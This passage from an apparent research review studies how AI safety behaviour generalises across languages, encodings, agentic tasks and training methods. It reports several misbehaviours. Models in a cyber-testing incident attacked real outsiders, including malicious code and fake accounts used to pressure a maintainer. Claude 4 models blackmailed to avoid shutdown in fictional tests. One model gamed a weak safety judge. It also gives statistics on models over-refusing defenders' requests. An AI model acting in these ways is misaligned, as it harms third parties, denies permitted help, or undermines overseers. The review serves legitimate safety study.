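These experiments may overstate how easily refusals spread across languages. Meta had already given the original models safety training, and removing one internal pattern may have left other parts of that training in place for DPO to reconnect. The safety test contained only harmful requests, so it could not measure over-refusal. Neither could the multilingual exam of general knowledge, on which scores barely changed. Among the ready-made models in the study, GPT-OSS-20B had the best safety scores, with at most 2% harmful answers in any language. It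 nearly always replied with the same one-sentence refusal in English.

### When English is the weaker language

English is not always a model's safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. The configurations were models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, each run at several sampling settings. Each configuration was given 315 harmful requests in ten languages and answered every request ten times.

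To find out where failures come from, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where statisticians separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. They model the probability that model j responds safely to request i in language L as

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]).

Here σ turns any number into a probability, θⱼ is the model's general safety, and δⱼL is an adjustment for that model in that language. βᵢ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γL is the difficulty the language adds to every request, and τᵢL is the difficulty it adds to this request in particular. αᵢ measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

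If a model refuses a request about weapons in English but answers it in Swahili, the cause could be the model's weakness in Swahili (δ), the effect of Swahili on models in general (γ), or something about this request in Swahili (τ). An overall failure rate combines all three effects. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest values of τ were mostly for requests about physical harms, such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values.

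Measured by δ, GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were safer in other languages. Across its 16 configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand Bengali accounts for little of this difference, since the researchers classed only 2.2% of Grok's Bengali responses as incomprehension, and correcting for these changed the rates by less than a percentage point. They also read 300 pairs of responses and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language.

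Of the 61 configurations, 22 did worse in English, but this result is less general than it sounds because 20 of them come from just five models, each run with four settings. Those 20 are all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones, and the other two are Claude configurations. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3%, so its differences between languages are probably small. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worse in English, but eight Grok configurations were no longer among them and eight GPT configurations were. Which models do worse in English therefore depends partly on the requests.

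A model can also look safe because it is unable to do what was asked. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in English and five other languages. The model reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. On requests that it could attempt in all six languages, it gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 prompts in the other languages (9.3%). Including the lyrics requests would have made the English results look worse for a reason unrelated to safety.

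Other recent results confirm that a model's safety in English is a poor predictor of its safety in other languages, which can be higher or lower. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks on Olmo-3.1-32B succeeded 0% of the time in English and 13.7% after translation, while the Llama model in the same comparison was most vulnerable in English. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across the four languages, which include English, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three.

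Krasnodębska and colleagues controlled the training data, so their results show what English-only training leaves out. Zhang and colleagues compared finished commercial models whose training data are unknown, so their results show only that the gap between languages can go in either direction in finished models. Both studies give developers reason to test each language separately. According to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), claims of broad coverage are no substitute for this testing. Its audit of 21 resources found that such claims often did not hold when the auditors looked at the data for a single language.

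### Text in unusual formats

Encoded text is a more extreme change of form. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode texts in nine codes or ciphers. Some texts were harmless, some were harmful requests, and some were the opening words of a harmful answer. The models could decode only simple codes that are common in training text, so the safety comparison used four of the easiest.

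Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 71% of the encoded harmless texts, 46% of the harmful requests and 51% of the harmful answers. GPT-4o recovered 48%, 42% and 47% of the same sets, respectively. Claude's safety training evidently had some effect on encoded text, while GPT-4o decoded harmful answers almost as often as harmless texts.

Maskey and colleagues count Claude's lower score on harmful requests as over-refusal, because the user asked Claude only to decode the message, not to answer the question in it. This is reasonable for a moderator who needs to know what a message says, though a cautious developer might disagree. The scores also measure refusal only indirectly. The harmless texts differed from the harmful ones in length and style, and a single wrong word counted as a failure, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the texts were to decode.

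The researchers then added safeguards to GPT-4o. A filter that rejects statistically unusual text cut the recovery of harmless texts from 48% to 26%, but did no better at separating harmful texts from harmless ones. They also tested Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o still recovered 41% of the harmful requests when Llama Guard checked the encoded input. Checking the decoded output instead reduced that to 5%, while recovery of harmless texts stayed at 49%.

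The same classifier checked the input and the output, but only the output was in a form it could process. This illustrates safety-capability parity, since a safeguard can't reliably classify text it can't process. The drawback of checking the output was that the classifier blocked the decoding of nearly every harmful request, even for users with a good reason to want it.

### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

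Halloran's tests with harmless-looking tool requests mainly examined whether a model notices harm. In a July 2026 incident, a model went ahead even though it could recognise the harm when asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems by having each try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

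According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 by the company's own model, Mythos 5. In the most severe case (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

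During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained its actions. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of the context with a summary so the model has room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

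They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it prepared, attempted or completed an attack in all 25 runs.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary reduced this to 3 runs in 25. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that even three is worrying, rightly, since the instruction was explicit. Still, the direct prohibition usually worked, whereas sixteen facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop made no difference. This suggests that prompts should state limits outright, though developers can only prohibit what they have thought of.

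Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and slight or absent in the rest.

Of several possible explanations, Järviniemi and colleagues favour what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and in 90% of its responses it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that he was not, although many human programmers have such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that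 training rewarded task completion too strongly, which would make this a case of competing objectives, but they had no access to the training process and describe the evidence as indirect.

They also suggest that alignment training generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would be mismatched generalisation. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A question about harm gives the model a cue that the task lacked and may change what it considers, so a good answer doesn't show that the model was weighing the harm as it worked.

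The summary may also have contributed. It described a model already far into an attack, and earlier behavior in the context can serve as an example for later behavior. Giving the model the same 16 clarifications before it had planned anything would test this.

Finally, the follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. This is a serious problem for GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers left out of their main analysis of the incident. It is less serious for Mythos 5, which rarely concluded that its tool results were fabricated.

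Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. In each one, a model has a permitted target but could attack an outsider instead. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
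|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. The low rates for newer Claude models are encouraging, but these models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. The evidence all comes from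 cybersecurity challenges with safeguards off, where attacking something is the assigned task, so the rates provide little evidence of how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

### Requests from people defending computers

People who protect computer systems need to discuss attacks, and their questions can sound like an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) studied 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They examined responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024, using a program that searched for typical phrases of refusal or warning.

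It counted 12.2% as refusals. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates were highest for securing a system's settings (43.8%) and analysing malicious software (34.3%), while questions about reading system logs drew no refusals at all. Wording and stated authorization also made a difference:

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
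| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without a sign of authorization | 11.6% |
| With a sign of authorization, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| With attack vocabulary and a sign of authorization | 50.0% |

The last three rows are surprising because stating that the user has permission should make a request more acceptable. Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The statement may draw attention to the sensitivity of the request, or models may have learned that people trying to get past safeguards often claim to be authorized. A model can't check such a claim. If most of the claims in its safety training came from attackers, treating one as a bad sign would be a reasonable inference from that data, though wrong for these students.

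The published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests, roughly 120, contained attack vocabulary, and that requests without it accounted for nearly nine in ten refusals. The rates also imply that only about ten requests had both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorization, so the 50% refusal rate for this group is based on about five refusals.

The requests with and without attack vocabulary were different requests from different moments in the competition, and those with it may have asked for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. A better test is to change the wording and keep the task. The researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the signs of authorization, and the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of the fall may be due to chance, since a model that refuses once may comply on a second try.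 Rerunning the original wording would show how much.

The program also counted too many refusals. It flagged 50% of a sample of 200 responses, while human annotators judged 35% to be refusals. One pattern it searches for is a warning that something "could be used for" harm, which can also appear in a helpful answer. Such warnings are probably more common when a request mentions an exploit, so this error may exaggerate the effect of vocabulary as well as the overall refusal rate. The direction of the results is believable, but their exact sizes are not reliable.

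Individual words predict refusal only weakly. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using attack vocabulary and signs of authorization scored 0.572, while one using embeddings of the whole request scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have refused requests whose general content resembled something harmful, rather than just reacting to a list of forbidden words.

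### How surface cues cause opposite errors

Resemblance is a surface cue in the sense that it leaves out who is asking, what they own and what will happen next. A simplified model shows why relying on it causes both over-refusal and missed harm. Suppose a system gives each request a score for its resemblance to harmful training examples and refuses anything above a threshold. These scores are invented:

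| Request | Right response | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a company's network | Refuse | 0.9 |
| Explain how the malware on my own server works | Help | 0.8 |
| Kill a Python process | Help | 0.6 |
| Add the login key from a stranger's email | Refuse or warn | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system wrongly refuses both harmless requests and wrongly adds the stranger's key. Raising the threshold to 0.85 stops the wrong refusals, but the system still adds the key. Lowering it to 0.1 makes the system refuse to add the key, but it also refuses every other request. No threshold handles all four requests correctly, because both harmless requests score higher than the request to add the key. More training on obviously harmful requests may only move the threshold. To change the order of the scores, the system has to use other information, such as where the key came from.

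The same model explains some of the failures with languages and formats. If a system learned its scores from English examples, a harmful request in Slovenian may score lower than its English equivalent, and encoded text may score close to zero until it is decoded. In a long task, the user may ask for something permitted and the harm may come from a step the system chose itself, which leaves no harmful request to score.

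Models differ in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not only in how readily they refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* paired harmful prompts with harmless "twins" in several languages. GPT-OSS-20B, which refused strongly, also refused 32% to 45% of the harmless twins. More permissive models were easier to attack in languages other than English. A few models, such as Qwen3.5-27B on one of the two benchmarks, resisted most attacks and refused few of the twins, so some of the over-refusal in other models is avoidable.

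## What improves behaviour on requests that nobody anticipated?

Pseudo-labelling, multilingual training and RAG-Pref's store of tool requests improved behaviour by adding examples close to the requests that models later received. A developer can add such examples only after learning which ones are missing. Other remedies are meant to make behaviour depend less on whether the examples cover a request, by changing the form of the demonstrations, the way a system chooses its answer, or what the model learns from its training data.

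### Choosing and rewriting demonstrations

Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's demonstrations by hand and did not measure which features made them work. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, developed a procedure for choosing and rewriting them. It starts by estimating how much each candidate demonstration c changes a quality v, such as safety, in a base model's answers:

value impact = average over requests q of [v(answer to q with c) − v(answer to q without c)].

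Hua and colleagues took candidate demonstrations from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and SORRY-Bench, which tests refusals. The base model answered 50 requests with and without each demonstration, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The average difference in score is the demonstration's value impact. They kept the 20 best demonstrations from each source and had GPT-4o rewrite them in several styles.

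One style combined a friendly tone, more detail and a three-part structure. For ordinary examples, it raised the average impact over six qualities from 0.18 to 1.02 but hardly affected safety. For refusals, it cut the safety impact from 1.93 to 0.31. A separate refusal style, which declines, explains why and offers safer help, raised the safety impact to 2.19.

Hua and colleagues then searched for the best sets of three. These results are scores from 1 to 5 on the requests Lin and colleagues used, excluding the 50 above. The average covers all six qualities.

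| Demonstrations | Llama-2-7B: average / safety | Mistral-7B: average / safety | OLMo-7B: average / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 4.15 / 4.42 | 4.50 / 4.89 | 3.51 / 2.70 |
| RIDE, three ordinary examples | 3.95 / 2.81 | 4.55 / 4.13 | 3.41 / 1.79 |
| RIDE, two ordinary examples and a refusal | 4.16 / 4.45 | 4.60 / 4.89 | 3.48 / 2.69 |

Replacing one ordinary example with a refusal made every model much safer but slightly less helpful (from 4.09 to 3.95 on Llama). On MT-Bench, which contains no harmful requests, the set without a refusal had the best overall score on all three models. The set with the refusal is about as safe as URIAL, so RIDE's main contribution is a repeatable way to produce such a prompt.

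RIDE adds almost no coverage, since the prompt still contains three fixed examples. The form of the examples seems to matter more than their similarity to the request. On Llama, retrieving the most similar candidates gave a safety score of only 2.75, and an unrewritten set of two ordinary examples and a refusal gave 2.55. These sets also contained different examples from RIDE's, so style may not explain the whole difference. When Hua and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen candidates the same way, the mixed set's safety impact was 2.23, compared with 2.24 for the carefully chosen one. Meade and colleagues likewise found that the kind of answer a demonstration gives can matter more than its topic.

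None of these experiments tested unfamiliar kinds of harm. The harmful test requests came from the same collection as the 50 used for selection, and the other benchmarks measured helpfulness. GPT-4o also both rewrote the examples and graded the results, so the grades may be biased towards its own style. The scoring is done only once, and after that the prompt takes about as much compute to run as URIAL. A likelier drawback is that answers become less varied, because the examples encourage the model to give every answer the same three-part structure.

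### Sampling nearby preferences

A familiar request can come from a user with unfamiliar taste in answers. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, represent that taste as a direction, v = (cos θ, sin θ), where cos θ is the weight on helpfulness and sin θ is the weight on verbosity (length and detail). At 0° only helpfulness counts, and at 45° the two count equally. A reward model scores each answer on both qualities, and the answer's value to the user is the weighted sum of the scores.

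They define the preference coverage gap as

Gap = V_user \ N_ε(V_train),

which is every direction a user might want, minus those within a small distance ε of a direction in the training data. Their method, Robust Preference Selection (RPS), handles a target direction in the gap in three steps:

1. It picks five directions within 30° of the target, where the model may have had more training.
2. The model writes one answer for each direction, with the weights stated in its system prompt.
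3. The reward model scores all five answers, and RPS returns the one with the highest value under the user's original weights.

If the target is 45°, both weights are about 0.71. An answer that scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity then has a weighted total of 99, and one that scores 90 and 40 has a total of 92. RPS returns the first, although someone who cared mostly about helpfulness would prefer the second.

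Mao and colleagues prove that RPS gives a better result on average than drawing five answers at the target direction and keeping the best. The proof assumes that nearby directions produce better answers, which is most of what a sceptic would question, so the experiments carry more weight. They compared RPS with exactly that baseline, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons RPS won, for two of the three datasets:

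| Model's training | UltraFeedback, 10° | UltraFeedback, 45° | HelpSteer2, 10° | HelpSteer2, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On stated preference directions | 55.1 | 69.1 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| DPO | 51.5 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 94.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 69% comes from the first row. The highest result is 94.3%, and human judges also strongly favoured RPS in that case (85.5%). The gains for the DPO model were small throughout. Only the first model was trained on preference directions, so the angle measures unfamiliarity only for that model. For the other two, a larger angle is a request for more detail.

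The tests covered unfamiliar preferences but no unfamiliar harms. Each traded helpfulness against verbosity, and a small change in the weights on these two should change the best answer only slightly. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail at a hard safety threshold. If the right response is a refusal for one preference direction and instructions for a neighbouring one, borrowing the neighbour's answer could be dangerous.

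RPS makes the model less dependent on having trained for the exact preference, though it doesn't add training coverage. It requires the reward model to score answers accurately for that preference. It also generates five answers per request, which is the same number as the baseline but takes about five times the computation of an ordinary reply.

### Falling back when the nearest example is distant

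A retrieval system could use a minimum similarity, as in the example of the flatmate's messages, to detect requests unlike any in its store, then give a cautious default answer or pass them to a person. This reduces the harm from a gap in the store without filling it, and the reviewed requests can become new demonstrations.

Neither Halloran's system nor that of Chen and colleagues has such a threshold, so their results can't show how well a fallback would work. A fallback's value depends on how many unfamiliar harmful requests fall below the threshold and how many legitimate ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system receives 10,000 requests a day, and 20 of them are harmful and unlike anything in the store. Of those 20, 15 fall below the threshold, along with 3% of all other requests, or about 300. A default refusal would block about 300 other requests to stop 15 harmful ones.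 Human review would avoid most of those refusals, but someone would have to read about 315 requests a day while users waited.

Raising the threshold would catch more of the remaining five but increase both drawbacks. These would fall more heavily on people who have rare jobs or write in less common languages, because their requests are more likely to resemble nothing in the store.

A threshold also doesn't catch harmful requests that closely resemble harmless examples, such as the request to add a stranger's login key. A fair test of the fallback would remove one category of harm from the store, test requests from that category alongside unusual but legitimate ones, and report how many of each fell below the threshold.

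### Training across different wordings

A model may refuse a plainly worded harmful request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this dependence on wording by training a model on groups of prompts that share an intent. Each group includes anchors, which are multiple-choice or similar questions that a program can mark reliably. The other prompts are open-ended and include common ways of disguising a harmful request. A language model has to judge the answers to these, and its judgements are less reliable.

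An obvious way to encourage consistency is to penalise differences in score within a group. But the model can reduce that penalty by getting worse at the easier prompts. If it scores 0.9 on the anchors and 0.5 on the open-ended prompts, dropping to 0.5 on both removes the penalty just as well as rising to 0.9 on both. Wang and colleagues' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), uses a one-sided penalty:

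penalty = Σ (R_c − R_anchor)².

The sum covers the open-ended prompts c, and R is the negative of the average reward, so lower is better. Training treats R_anchor as a constant when calculating this penalty's effect, so the penalty pushes the open-ended scores towards the anchor's without directly moving the anchor. If an open-ended score is suspiciously high, perhaps because the model has learned to fool the judge, the penalty pushes it down.

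Wang and colleagues tried this with a deliberately poor judge that rewarded any open-ended answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon received nearly perfect rewards but became no safer by a stricter judge's standard. Training with AIR produced the same rewards and also made the model safer by that standard.

The main experiment used Qwen-2.5-14B, trained on a mixture of safety, moral and mathematics problems. The held-out prompts were made with different models and procedures. The table shows the safety results for GRPO, the online method described earlier. "All" is the percentage of groups in which the model handled every version correctly.

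| Training | Familiar contexts: single prompts | Familiar contexts: all | Held-out contexts: single prompts | Held-out contexts: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.92 | 71.15 | 73.04 | 13.73 |
| GRPO with two-sided penalty | 82.15 | 35.40 | 62.25 | 8.82 |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.46 | 84.62 | 88.24 | 60.78 |

Averaged over the three subjects, AIR raised the held-out "all" score from 23.05% to 56.54%. AIR and plain GRPO trained on the same groups of prompts, so AIR's gain over plain GRPO came from how training used the data, not from extra coverage. The AIR model still mishandled at least one prompt in about 39% of the held-out safety groups. The shift was mainly in how the prompts presented a request, so these results are weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of harm.

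AIR requires several answers to several versions of each problem during training, but no extra computation when the model answers users. Someone also has to decide which prompts share an intent, which is difficult because context can change the right answer. For example, reading the messages on a phone is fine if the phone is yours. Wang and colleagues found that too strong a penalty lowered accuracy, and suggest that it suppresses useful differences between prompts. A model that refused everything would fail the mathematics problems, but the main tests include no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

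### Teaching reasons

A rule against hacking may not help a model when a request involves a stranger's login key, because the request doesn't look like hacking. The reason behind the rule, that people should not gain access without the owner's consent, applies directly. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 puts more weight on explaining why the model should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for a few high-stakes cases.

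Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of explanations. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down in tests with fictional scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats, while the tests required the model to act with tools.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. The average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values and obligations. They removed those instructions before training on the responses, and the rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when all the datasets were the same size, so the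 amount of data does not explain the difference.

The most useful dataset for this question was quite unlike the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant answers thoughtfully without having to act. With 3 million tokens, it matched the results of a dataset of test-like scenarios about 28 times as large, and it also led to better behaviour on a broader automated assessment. This is good evidence that the training depended less on examples covering the situations the model would face, since the model improved at acting on its own after training only on conversations.

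It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step the misalignment rate was 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in many ways besides their reasoning. Producing the data also takes several passes by a capable model, though the trained model needs no extra step when it answers. The three tests count harmful actions, so they would not reveal an increase in over-refusal.

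Reinforcement learning may also teach broad dispositions. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data and under adversarial pressure.

### Descriptions without demonstrations

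Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. If documents were enough, developers could describe good behaviour in general terms instead of demonstrating it in every setting.

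Two other studies give reasons for doubt. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, one model was trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs chose a safe action, with their reasons for avoiding the alternative, and a second on documents in which the AIs chose badly. Both models then received reasoning training but no safety training. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On tests that required actions, neither differed significantly from a model that had seen no such documents. In chat tests, both kinds of document helped somewhat, so their subject may have mattered more than the behaviour they described. OpenAI tested only one collection of documents, and these were about AIs in general, whereas Anthropic's described the character that Claude was supposed to have.

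Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested coverage more directly. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained models on documents about a charter with seven clauses. The models then learned to follow five of the clauses from demonstrations in fine-tuning. On the two clauses that were not demonstrated, the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but Gemma-3-27B's only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions, so some of the improvement came from the examples.

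Fine-tuning also easily overrode what the models had learned from the documents. In another experiment, each fine-tuning example was consistent with both the charter and a policy of choosing the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the GLM model followed the charter 90% of the time. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still knew and endorsed the charter about as well as before.

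The charter may be an unusually hard case. Its clauses are mostly procedures, such as how to choose between equally qualified crews, and a model could not infer one clause from another. A moral reason is related to much of what a model has already read, so it may carry over more easily. The effect of the conflicting examples is more worrying for ordinary training, because a large dataset is likely to contain some answers that contradict the developer's principles.

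### Training a model to apply new principles

Another option is to leave the principles in the prompt and train the model to apply them. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to write a draft, check it against a list of principles, and revise it if necessary. They drew each list at random from 125 principles, so the models could not succeed by learning one fixed set. For the main test they used 16 principles that had not appeared in training.

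Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers followed the principles better, and preferred the trained models to their untrained versions with an ordinary system prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The trained models still won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons against untrained models prompted to criticise and revise their own drafts. Human judges also favoured the trained models, by a slightly smaller margin than Claude did.

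Principles from medicine and finance differed more from those used in training. Against the ordinary system prompt, the trained models won 63.0% to 90.5% of medical comparisons and 51.5% to 82.4% of financial ones. The lowest figure, for Mistral-7B, is indistinguishable from chance. Training therefore made most of the models less dependent on having seen a principle before. The developer still has to write a principle that covers the request, but one principle can cover many requests that no stored example resembles.

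The method produced almost as many refusals as the system prompt, 3,179 compared with 3,224. Blunt refusals, with no explanation or alternative, fell from 18.1% of the total to 7.5%. The similar totals are mildly reassuring about over-refusal, but they provide little evidence about ordinary use because many of the test requests were provocative. The method also did not make the models noticeably safer by default. With no principles in the prompt, attacks on a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 7.5% of the time both before and after training.

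The main drawback is the extra computation. The trained models wrote an average of 1,424 tokens per request, about six times as many as with an ordinary system prompt, and most of these were drafts and criticism written before the final answer.

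## What does a passed safety test say about prompts outside the test?

Most of the safety scores described so far come from a few hundred requests. Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 200 harmful requests, and Halloran tested RAG-Pref on 115. How strongly a good score suggests that a system is safe for everyone who uses it depends on the number of requests, where they came from and how the answers were graded.

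### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a model handles all 200 requests in a test correctly. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since a model that fails once in a thousand requests will usually pass. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^200. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.49%.

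*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the bound at about 3/n for n tests. The bound is therefore about 1.5% for 200 requests and 2.6% for 115. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

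If someone produced the 200 requests by rewording 20 originals, they contain much less information than 200 independent requests. Sending the same request ten times, as Halloran did, shows how reliably the model refuses that request but adds little information about other requests.

The bound also covers only requests drawn in the same way as the test. If the developer picked the 200 at random from English requests about cybercrime, the failure rate on such requests is probably below 1.5%. The result places no limit on the failure rate for requests in Slovenian or tasks that involve tools.

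Even for prompts within the test's range, a 1.5% failure rate may mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A service that receives 10,000 requests within that range each day could have about 150 failures a day, even if its model passed every prompt in the test.

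### A small share of unfamiliar requests

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of a system's traffic is familiar, meaning close to the requests its developer built and tested it on, and fails 0.5% of the time. The other 5% is unfamiliar and fails 20% of the time. The true failure rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.475% + 1% = 1.475%.

About two thirds of all failures come from the 5% of requests that are unfamiliar. A test made of familiar requests would show a failure rate of about 0.5%, a third of the true rate, and a larger test of the same kind would only estimate that 0.5% more precisely. If unfamiliar requests grew to 10% of the total, the true rate would rise to 2.45% without any change in the model.

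A random sample of real traffic avoids this bias but is inefficient. Of 200 requests, about ten would be unfamiliar, and about one such sample in 20 would contain no failures. Testing 200 familiar and 200 unfamiliar requests and weighting the two results by their share of traffic gives a better estimate. This requires knowing which requests are unfamiliar and how common they are.

Real differences between familiar and new prompts can be larger than in this example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guard models, which screen requests before another model answers them. One guard model, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts were almost all harmful, while over a third of the public ones were harmless. This difference in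 the mix explains little of the drop, because the model was also about 91% accurate on harmless prompts.

A typical public prompt is a request for a script that hijacks a computer. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's supplier database. Young suspects that the model had overfitted to public prompts or trained on them, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so the drop reflects their difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity.

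### A mathematical limit on error in a new domain

It would be useful to limit the failure rate on unfamiliar requests without having to grade the answers to them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for classifiers that choose between two labels, such as "refuse" and "answer":

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

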